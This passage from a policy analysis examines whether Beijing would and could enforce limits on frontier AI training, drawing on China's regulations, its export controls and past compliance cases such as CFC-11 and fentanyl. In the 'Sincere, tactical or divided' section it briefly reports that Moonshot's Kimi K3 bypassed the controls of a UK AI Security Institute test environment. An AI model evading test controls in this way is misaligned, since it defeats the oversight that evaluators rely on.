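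Chinese local leaders depend on their superiors for promotion, and good economic results have traditionally helped them get it. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies had grown faster. Other scholars give more weight to personal connections, and Beijing has told its personnel departments since 2013 not to judge officials on growth alone. But superiors can measure growth, investment and AI adoption every year, which they cannot do for catastrophes that a cautious official prevented.

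Officials also answer for visible failures, and in AI those are mostly political. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that policymakers worry more about deepfakes of leaders, wrong answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and chatbots that make users dependent or stir up unrest. The security assessments in China's filing system concentrate on such problems. A developer can expect trouble quickly if its model gives a forbidden answer, but may go years without anyone noticing that it never tests whether the model helps with biological weapons. A sensible manager with limited staff would therefore assign them to preventing forbidden answers.

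Chan adds that Chinese companies, and apparently policymakers too, think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off because China has less compute and progress there is slower. This would help explain how Beijing can believe in the danger, write about it every September and still put off expensive precautions. But that explanation is harder to sustain now that National Technical Committee 260 says the self-accelerating trend has already appeared.

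### September's answer to the slowdown calls

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September called for an AI slowdown. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese reactions were hostile, partly because of this request. To a Chinese official, the essay could easily look like a plan for China to stop first.

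Within a day, the nationalist tabloid Global Times said the essay looked reasonable but hid an agenda against China's AI sector, according to a Newsweek report relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. On 14 September, an editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it argued, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. It also said the executives wanted favourable policy at home and enthusiastic investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the editorial ended by recommending cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone, and it welcomed the planned dialogue.

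The Foreign Ministry's remark about "fear-mongering" the same day was narrower than many reports suggested. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). He was not asked whether AI should develop more slowly. But when asked about the dangers of AI a day later, Guo called on governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" so that AI did not get out of control, and said that no country or company could find a solution alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

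Global Times devoted two longer articles to American motives. The first, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. That argument could be made against any American position on the pace of AI, so it reflects distrust more than the content of any particular proposal.

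The second article's commercial argument deserves more attention. It pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company had not slowed its own work. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that established companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while smaller companies and later entrants would struggle. The criticism of Anthropic's conduct became somewhat weaker on 30 November, when Amodei and Altman each said that their companies had slowed internal development. Liu's argument still holds, and it applies to Zhipu and MiniMax as much as to any American start-up.

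These critics object specifically to a limit written by American companies. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia made the same distinction when he said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). But he also called AI a "core sovereignty capability", which suggests that a limit with Chinese co-authors would meet resistance too.

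At least one engineer inside the laboratories, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, described the race as a trap. Liu, who distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). His complaint would support a rule that bound everyone, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI did not write it.

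### The Hong Kong forum

A more detailed Chinese answer came on 2 December at a governance forum in Hong Kong, which Tsinghua organised with two other universities. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting from the South China Morning Post.

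Gao would, however, accept limits on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Taken literally, this exception covers much of what worries Amodei, and it could reach the fifth level of restraint if the only safe course were not to build such a system. Its effect depends on who decides that a system qualifies, and when. If a regulator may act only after a model has changed its goals, the limit will come too late.

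Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the boundaries they have set (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). He also thinks that recursive self-improvement has already begun in the industry (DonanımHaber, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). If he is right on both counts, Gao's exception needs tests during training and before release, and the power to stop either, which Gao did not propose.

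Gong Ke wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict rules and innovation coexist, and urged mandatory incident reporting. He also asked the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The incident channel still lacks such an agreement. The aviation comparison is more demanding than Gong made it sound. Aircraft makers may not sell a new airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified it, and the same rule for AI would require a regulator to certify every frontier model before its release.

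The advisers are influential, but they do not speak for the government, and the forum adopted no rule. Xinhua's report from that day quotes university leaders on education and legal frameworks but omits the dispute about pace. The advisers' remarks are therefore better evidence of what experts are allowed to say in public than of what Beijing has decided.

### Sincere, tactical or divided

A government that sincerely feared catastrophic AI would at some point accept some loss for the sake of caution, but no public account describes a Chinese regulator holding back a valuable model because of such a risk. Regulators had an obvious occasion to do so in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot had already published the model's weights, and it later released a stronger version.

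There are smaller signs of sincerity. The first warnings appeared two years before Amodei's essay, so they were not a reply to it. In May 2026 three agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk, and officials have started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Enforcing the standard against a flagship product would be much harder than drafting it.

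Beijing may talk about safety as a tactic to gain international standing and access to chips. It has already committed resources to gaining standing. It founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places, a series of regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These commitments confirm that Beijing wants to lead, but they don't rule out that it also fears accidents.

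If Beijing talks about AI risk to get chips, an offer to accept inspections or a limit on training in return for looser export controls would confirm it. Beijing has complained about the controls since Geneva, but no such offer has become public. Reports that it discouraged H200 orders also count against this reading, although it may want chipmaking equipment more than finished chips. Some of the talk is also addressed to a domestic audience. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his warning about advanced American models in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine. According to Vesti.bg, he listed six AI risks, with political security first, and also named attacks on critical infrastructure.

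Chen's list supports the idea that the agencies disagree. His ministry fears foreign models and hostile messages, the Cyberspace Administration warns about runaway agents, the economic ministries want adoption, and the diplomats want the UN in charge. Clearer evidence of division would be one agency fighting to stop another, for example if the cyberspace regulator blocked a flagship model over the industry ministry's objections, or if the industry ministry forced the regulator to withdraw a safety rule. Neither has happened in public, but Chinese ministries rarely quarrel where outsiders can see. The May guidelines suggest agreement, because the cyberspace regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry signed them together. China still has no comprehensive AI law, which could equally reflect deadlock or a decision to let the industry grow first.

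The record better fits a fourth possibility, that China's leaders mean what they say about losing control of AI but rank that risk below growth, self-reliance and political stability. That ranking would produce annual warnings, voluntary frameworks and strict tests for political content without any quarrel between ministries. It could change quickly after a serious accident with a Chinese model, which would threaten stability as well as safety. Short of an accident, the mandatory standard for agents is the best thing to watch. If the final text lets regulators hold back a product that companies are ready to sell, and regulators use that power on a leading developer, there will be good reason to doubt the third premise.

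## Whether Beijing can make its companies comply

Beijing can stop a Chinese AI company from launching a chatbot, selling itself to an American buyer or sending its founder abroad, but no Chinese rule in force prevents the company from training a more dangerous model. To enforce a limit on training, Beijing would need the legal power to impose it, the ability to detect violations, and the willingness to punish a successful company. It has the legal power, or can create it within months. Its ability to detect violations depends on how visible the forbidden activity is, and its willingness to punish has so far depended on what the rule is meant to protect.

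### Rules that start after training

The table shows where the main Chinese instruments take effect and whether they apply to models a company keeps for itself or weights it sends abroad.

| Instrument | Status | Where it acts | Internal models | Exported weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | In force since March 2022 | Around launch | No | No |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Release to the Chinese public | No | No |
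| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Use | No | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | General duties and state support | No specific limit | No |
| Rules on human-like services | In force since July 2026 | Release and use | No | No |
| Export catalogue | Registration since October 2026, licences proposed | Transfer abroad | Only if transferred | Yes |
| Comprehensive AI law | Promised | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

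The Interim Measures are the most important of these for chatbots. A company needs no permission to train a model. After training, it tests the model against a technical standard that covers training data, the model itself and safety measures, translated in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The 2024 version requires at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to be acceptable. The company submits its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, whose staff question the model themselves before the national regulator decides whether to approve it. The company must also file a description of its algorithm. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

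Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train and use an internal model of any strength without filing it. The same wording also exempts a model sold only to foreign customers. The measures do not mention model weights.

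Inspectors can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, but only for services the measures cover. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn it, order corrections and finally suspend the service, which is the serious threat to a company with millions of users.

The labelling rules apply later still, and require providers to add a visible label to AI-generated content and a hidden one to the file's data. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* mentions a late 2025 draft of the rules on human-like services. These rules cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional bonds with users, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents of this kind. Two of China's richest companies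 were therefore prepared to withdraw a product to meet a deadline, though the product was not central to their business.

People's Daily Online reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law supports basic AI research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. These are mostly tasks for the state. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, about half a percent of what Zhipu spent on research in six months.

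A comprehensive AI law could fill the gap before release, but nobody outside the government knows whether it will. In May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up work on one, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature this year, none of which concerns AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, a planning ministry official, repeated the promise on 3 November. He also promised safety standards for AI's "full life cycle", a phrase that could include training. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* argues that moving algorithm registration and security assessment from administrative rules into a law would make them easier to enforce. That change would not make the checks happen any earlier.

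Draft ethics rules from the industry ministry and ten other bodies, which Geopolitechs described when they were released, cover AI research itself. But the draft relied largely on review by companies' own ethics committees, and a committee that answers to management is unlikely to stop the company's most valuable project.

### The October rules on exported models

Chinese regulators began to address exported weights directly on 16 October 2026. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model crossed any one of three thresholds:

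- at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount, but four models exceeded the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

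The commerce ministry's reasons included safety. Its spokesperson said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft would ban exports of some technology that generates malicious code. It would also require a licence for some technology that finds software flaws, the ability that led Zhipu to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

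For open models, however, the licence would be nearly a formality. The spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases, in effect as soon as the company reports them, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026). API or app access would need no licence, because the model stays in China. The ministry would also exempt technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final, which a safety rule should discourage.

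So far only a registration requirement is in force. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and obtained the right to publish and license their models overseas. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, could not verify this. In late November, the technologies and activities the system would cover were still unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

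Beijing could turn this system into binding restraint with a fairly small change, by requiring a model to pass a safety test before its developer gets a licence for an open release. China would then have a condition on release, the fourth level of restraint, for its largest open models. The thresholds and the responsible ministries are already in the draft. Even with this change, a company could train a model above the thresholds and run it on its own servers in China without a licence.

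### Orders that companies obeyed

The state has repeatedly overridden commercial interests much larger than those at stake in a delayed model release. In November 2020 the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant Group's listing two days before the company was due to sell about $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest listing in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators a little over a week earlier, and regulators had summoned him the day before the suspension. Ant immediately halted the Hong Kong half of the listing and later restructured under the central bank's supervision. Regulators fined it 7.12 billion yuan in July 2023, and a share buyback that month valued it at about $79 billion, compared with more than $300 billion before the suspension.

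The Cyberspace Administration had suggested that the ride-hailing company Didi postpone its New York listing, according to The Wall Street Journal, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the regulator opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days after that, it ordered app stores to remove the app, and they did. Didi's share price fell by more than 80%, and the company left the New York exchange within a year. It also paid a fine of 8.03 billion yuan and could not register new users again until January 2023. Didi had ignored advice when the penalty was uncertain, but it had no practical way to resist a formal order.

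Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, shows that this power reaches beyond China's borders. It began in Beijing, closed its Chinese offices in 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it at the end of that year for about $2 billion. In early March 2026 the planning ministry summoned two of the founders and, without formally charging them, barred them from leaving China, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS*. FrenchWeb adds that any irregularities probably concerned reporting duties, and that such breaches do not usually lead to heavy punishment.

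In April, the ministry ordered the companies to undo the sale. By 12 June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete user data generated since 29 December, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The order also affected companies outside the deal. One billionaire founder said he was strictly separating his Chinese and American operations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026).

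Officials can also restrict individuals without acting against their companies. Since early 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies have needed approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Authorities choose them by their importance to the country as well as their rank. In September, authorities extended the restrictions to the spouses and children of some executives, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026) describes new entry-exit rules that would give officials a broader legal basis for such restrictions. The restrictions make the companies somewhat less appealing to engineers who want international careers,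 though nobody has measured the effect.

Guidance against Nvidia chips has been less effective. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Trump later described Beijing's resistance to H200 orders as a broad refusal, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. By May 2026, Chinese chipmakers held 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to an IDC figure in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls also contributed to that share. But DeepSeek trains on Nvidia chips, and Moonshot rents compute abroad. Beijing can discourage purchases at home more easily than it can stop companies from using the same chips abroad.

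Beijing made these interventions for financial stability, data security, self-reliance and to keep technology in China; none responded to a catastrophic risk. Gizmodo reported in September, as relayed by InternetUA, that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Claude. If the report is right, the regulator is willing to examine how leading developers run their systems, but its concern here was also not catastrophic risk but Chinese data reaching an American company. These cases show that Beijing sometimes overrules profitable companies, but they don't settle whether it would do so for safety.

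### Where control weakens

The Cyberspace Administration's first draft rules for generative AI, from April 2023, were much stricter than the final ones. The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (AGORA, 2023) covered research and development as well as public services. They required every provider to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Developers had to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, and if they found forbidden output, they had three months to retrain the model to prevent it from recurring. Regulators could fine serious offenders between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

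The final measures, issued three months later, exempted the research stage and dropped the fine and the retraining deadline. They required an assessment only for services capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people. Companies had to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their data, but no longer had to guarantee it. MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI* counts the rules among the most heavily amended in the regulator's history. It attributes the retreat to industry concerns and to competition with the United States, whose chip controls had already made Chinese companies' position uncertain. Other ministries also had more influence on the final text. The Cyberspace Administration had released the draft alone, but it issued the final measures with six other agencies and played a less prominent role in them, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. Those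 agencies included the planning and science ministries, which promote the industry.

This episode is the best evidence for the pessimist's third premise, because officials had written a rule that covered development and then removed it. But they removed it when Chinese models were far weaker and recursive self-improvement seemed remote, and the draft was mainly about content. A rule limited to the few developers of frontier models would also provoke fewer objections than one covering every laboratory and university.

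Campaigns against companies also lose force when economic priorities change. Jia and Wang (2023) observed that the final measures appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged big technology companies. Ant was fined the same month. The crackdown had lasted less than three years. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, with Jack Ma in the audience. A limit on frontier training would have to last longer than the crackdown did, including through periods of slow growth.

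Local governments can undermine a national rule even when Beijing is committed to it. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that the country's share of global Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and was back above 20% by September, probably because miners had hidden their locations instead of stopping. In the city of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, the Communist Party secretary had protected a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the power use to hide it. A court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power.

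A city that has subsidised a leading AI developer has similar, perhaps stronger, reasons to ignore violations, since AI is a national priority, which mining never was. Provincial offices also handle the first stage of chatbot filings, and DeepSeek's office belongs to the government of Zhejiang, which benefits from the company's success. Beijing can reduce this problem by putting a central agency in charge of overseeing frontier models, but the agency would need its own inspectors.

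### When a company obeys

A simple condition explains why the same government can remove an app in days and fail to stop Bitcoin mining. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule. The left side is the expected penalty. The numbers below are invented and serve only to illustrate the condition.

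| Invented example | Banned public app | Secret training run |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking the rule (G) | 100 million yuan | 3 billion yuan |
| Chance of detection (p) | 95% | 10% |
| Penalty (F) | 1 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Expected penalty (p × F) | 950 million yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Decision | Obey | Break the rule |

The penalty for the training run is ten times larger, but the company still expects to gain 2 billion yuan by cheating. To deter it through the fine alone, Beijing would have to raise the fine above 30 billion yuan. The largest fine it has imposed on a technology company is the 18.2 billion yuan that Alibaba paid in 2021. Beijing could also deter the company by raising the chance of detection above 30%. If inspectors catch the company before the run finishes, it loses the gain as well as paying the fine. It then compares the expected fine, p × F, with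 the expected gain, (1 − p) × G, and a detection chance of about 23% is enough to deter it.

A banned app is easy to detect because it needs customers. Users, competitors and app stores can all report it, and removing it ends most of the profit. A secret training run is harder to detect because it needs no customers, and a company can use chips it already owns to serve its products, so a large data centre or a high electricity bill doesn't prove that a secret run took place. China struggled to find Bitcoin machines even though they have only one use. Once training ends, the company can distil the secret model into a smaller, legal one and keep part of the gain, even if officials later order it to delete the original.

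A frontier training run is hard to hide completely, however, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks and dozens or hundreds of employees would know about it. Some of them might report it, especially for a reward. Cloud operators keep records of who uses their machines, and state investors can question companies such as DeepSeek. Beijing could therefore raise the chance of detecting a secret run at home well above the hypothetical 10% if it decided to look. Runs on rented compute abroad would be much harder for it to detect, and a foreign government could not rely on any of these checks if Beijing itself approved the secret run.

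The penalty must also be credible. When regulators removed Didi from app stores, Chinese passengers could switch to other Chinese services. Shutting down DeepSeek or Moonshot would help American competitors too, and would reduce the value of the state's own investment. Executives will therefore take a threat against the company less seriously. Threats against executives are more credible, because the authorities can ban a founder from travelling, or prosecute him, and keep the model in service. They banned Manus's founders from travelling before anyone had charged them. Beijing would have to make a secret training run illegal before it could deter one in the same way.

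## How earlier agreements fared with Chinese companies

Beijing has previously made promises that only companies or other commercial actors could keep. Four of them concerned an ozone-destroying gas, commercial hacking, fentanyl, and exports of missile and nuclear technology. In each case, people in China kept profiting from the forbidden activity or something close to it, foreigners exposed them, and Beijing responded. Compliance held up best where the legal alternative cost little more, and worst where sellers could switch to a product that nobody had yet banned.

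### CFC-11

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. The gas destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that China joined in 1991, required production to end worldwide by 2010. A legal replacement cost Chinese foam makers about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne more, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*, and some of them thought it made worse foam.

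Atmospheric measurements revealed the cheating. Without new production, the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster as old foam and equipment ran out of it. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline instead slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than the 2002–2012 average, an increase of a quarter.

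Two other measurements helped locate the source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, which suggested a northern source. CFC-11 in autumn air at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013. Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for at most half of the estimated increase.

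In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) attributed 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used stations in South Korea and Japan that pick up pollution from the Chinese mainland, and traced it back with models of the wind. Scientists thus needed about five years to report the new emissions and another year to identify the provinces.

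Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, got answers much faster by talking to the companies. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018), published less than two months after the first scientific paper, presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. According to Cooling Post, one company said local officials phoned before inspections and told it to shut the factory. Another kept a stock of the legal chemical "just for show". Companies that were caught faced confiscation and a fine of between 5,000 and 1 million yuan.

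The pressure on Beijing came mostly from publicity and the other members of the treaty. In June, UN Environment (2018) called for decisive action. A meeting in Ecuador later that year considered a declaration urging China to crack down, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. Chinese industry disputed the scale of the problem. Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, quotes an association that called marked consumption of CFC-11 in China "impossible".

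The environment ministry had started to act by then. According to *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019), the ministry demolished two secret plants in July 2018, one of them behind a seafood workshop. Inspectors then visited 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. Ten legal producers of a related gas set up a hotline offering up to 500,000 yuan for information. The main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, came from only 16 companies in China, which produced it as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at all 16 in two-week shifts and ordered the companies to install monitoring equipment.

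Emissions fell quickly. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs many of the measuring stations, puts global emissions at 52,000 tonnes in 2019, down from about 70,000 a year in 2014–2018. Emissions from eastern China fell from 15,000 tonnes to 5,000, below their level before the violation.

It is less certain how much of this fall Beijing's enforcement caused. NOAA dates the drop in eastern Chinese production to 2017–2018, so some producers may have stopped before the scientists published anything. The inspectors posted at the 16 carbon tetrachloride plants arrived too late to explain most of the drop, though they make a revival harder. China reported seizing about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at secret plants in 2018 and 2019, which is less than 1% of the extra amount eastern China was releasing each year. EIA argued in a later briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11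 Emissions*, that the enforcement data did not explain the scale of the emissions. Other producers probably closed before anyone found them.

The violation may also have been smaller than scientists first thought. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used a model to estimate that old foam and equipment alone could have emitted 26,000 to 56,000 tonnes of the gas a year in 2014–2018, which would mean that less came from secret factories. But old foam leaks slowly, so it does not easily explain the sudden drop in emissions in 2019.

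Penalties became tougher only after the emissions had fallen. *Exec gets prison for banned chemical* (Hou, 2020) reports that in April 2020 a court in Zhejiang sentenced a foam company's legal representative to ten months in prison, the first such sentence in China. The company forfeited 1.4 million yuan in profits and paid a 700,000 yuan fine. Financial penalties of this size would deter a company only if it expected to be caught at least two times out of three, so the prison sentence was probably the greater deterrent.

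China's record on related gases is mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the country's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often produce together with CFC-11, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. But global emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, were five times the reported level in 2023, and scientists traced 40% of them to eastern China (Environmental Health News, *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*). Destroying HFC-23 costs companies money and gives them nothing to sell, and the treaty requires them to do it only "to the extent practicable", which makes violations hard to prove.

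### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. A company can gain a lot from such theft, because a stolen design may save it years of research. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with stealing from companies including Westinghouse, which lost designs for nuclear power plants. As Xi's visit to Washington approached, Obama had also prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from such theft.

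Private security companies provided most of the public evidence on compliance. They investigate break-ins at their clients and link them to known groups by matching the hackers' tools, servers and habits. *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, reviewed 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). American security executives and government advisers concluded that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word (Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)).

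This decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. The charges against the army officers fit the timing better. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some in the Obama administration credited American pressure, including those charges. But Xi also had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking for private profit, because he was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them. FireEye thought both American pressure and Xi's own efforts had contributed.

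Some theft probably continued. FireEye found that 13 groups had broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016. Lawfare noted that the victims included semiconductor companies and an American aerospace company, and that FireEye described the threat as smaller but "more focused". The pledge covered only theft for commercial gain, not ordinary espionage. Hackers who steal the design of an aircraft part could be working for an air force, a manufacturer or both, so outsiders who discover a break-in cannot be sure it violated the pledge.

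In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. Many specialists believe that Chinese army units had reduced their commercial hacking and that the ministry and its contractors, who were more careful, took over much of the work.

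People still disagree about whether Chinese hacking fell, moved or became harder to see, and the evidence supports a bit of each. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, so its count would fall whether hackers broke in less often or hid better. But concealment alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 90% in two years, particularly since the army units had been rather careless before. The most plausible account is that hacking did decline, then partly recovered through other agencies as relations worsened and a trade war began.

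Beijing passed no law to carry out this promise and named no agency to investigate complaints. The phrase "knowingly support" also left Beijing free to blame criminals. The current dispute over distillation has a similar problem, since American agencies say only that Beijing probably knows about it.

### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Before 2019, Chinese chemists could stay within the law while making fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, by slightly altering the molecule each time the authorities banned a version. Xi promised Trump in Buenos Aires in December 2018 that he would close this loophole, and on 1 May 2019 China placed all fentanyl-related substances under control as a class. That November, a court in Hebei convicted nine people after a joint investigation with American officers.

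Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, so in a narrow sense Beijing kept its promise. But deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to nearly 74,000 in 2022. Chinese sellers had switched to precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Mexican criminal groups carried out the final steps. Many precursors also have legal uses, and when governments ban one, a chemist can often start from another. A United Nations commission voted in March 2022 to control three precursors, but China did not control them until September 2024.

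American customs officers and police detect the trade through seizures, laboratory analysis and undercover purchases. In 2023 prosecutors charged a company in Wuhan, Amarvel Biotech, after an undercover operation in which it sold precursors for shipment to the United States. Beijing condemned the operation as entrapment. The sellers' profits are tiny compared with the revenue of China's chemical industry, so stopping them would cost the economy little. But they are hard to find, because they are small firms among tens of thousands of chemical companies and can reopen under a new name.

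Both governments have used cooperation on fentanyl as a bargaining chip. Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It resumed cooperation after the Woodside summit in November 2023, when Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. In early 2025 Trump imposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. He halved it that November after meeting Xi in South Korea, and Beijing restricted exports of 13 precursor chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise tariffs, so Washington could no longer offer to lower it in exchange for cooperation.

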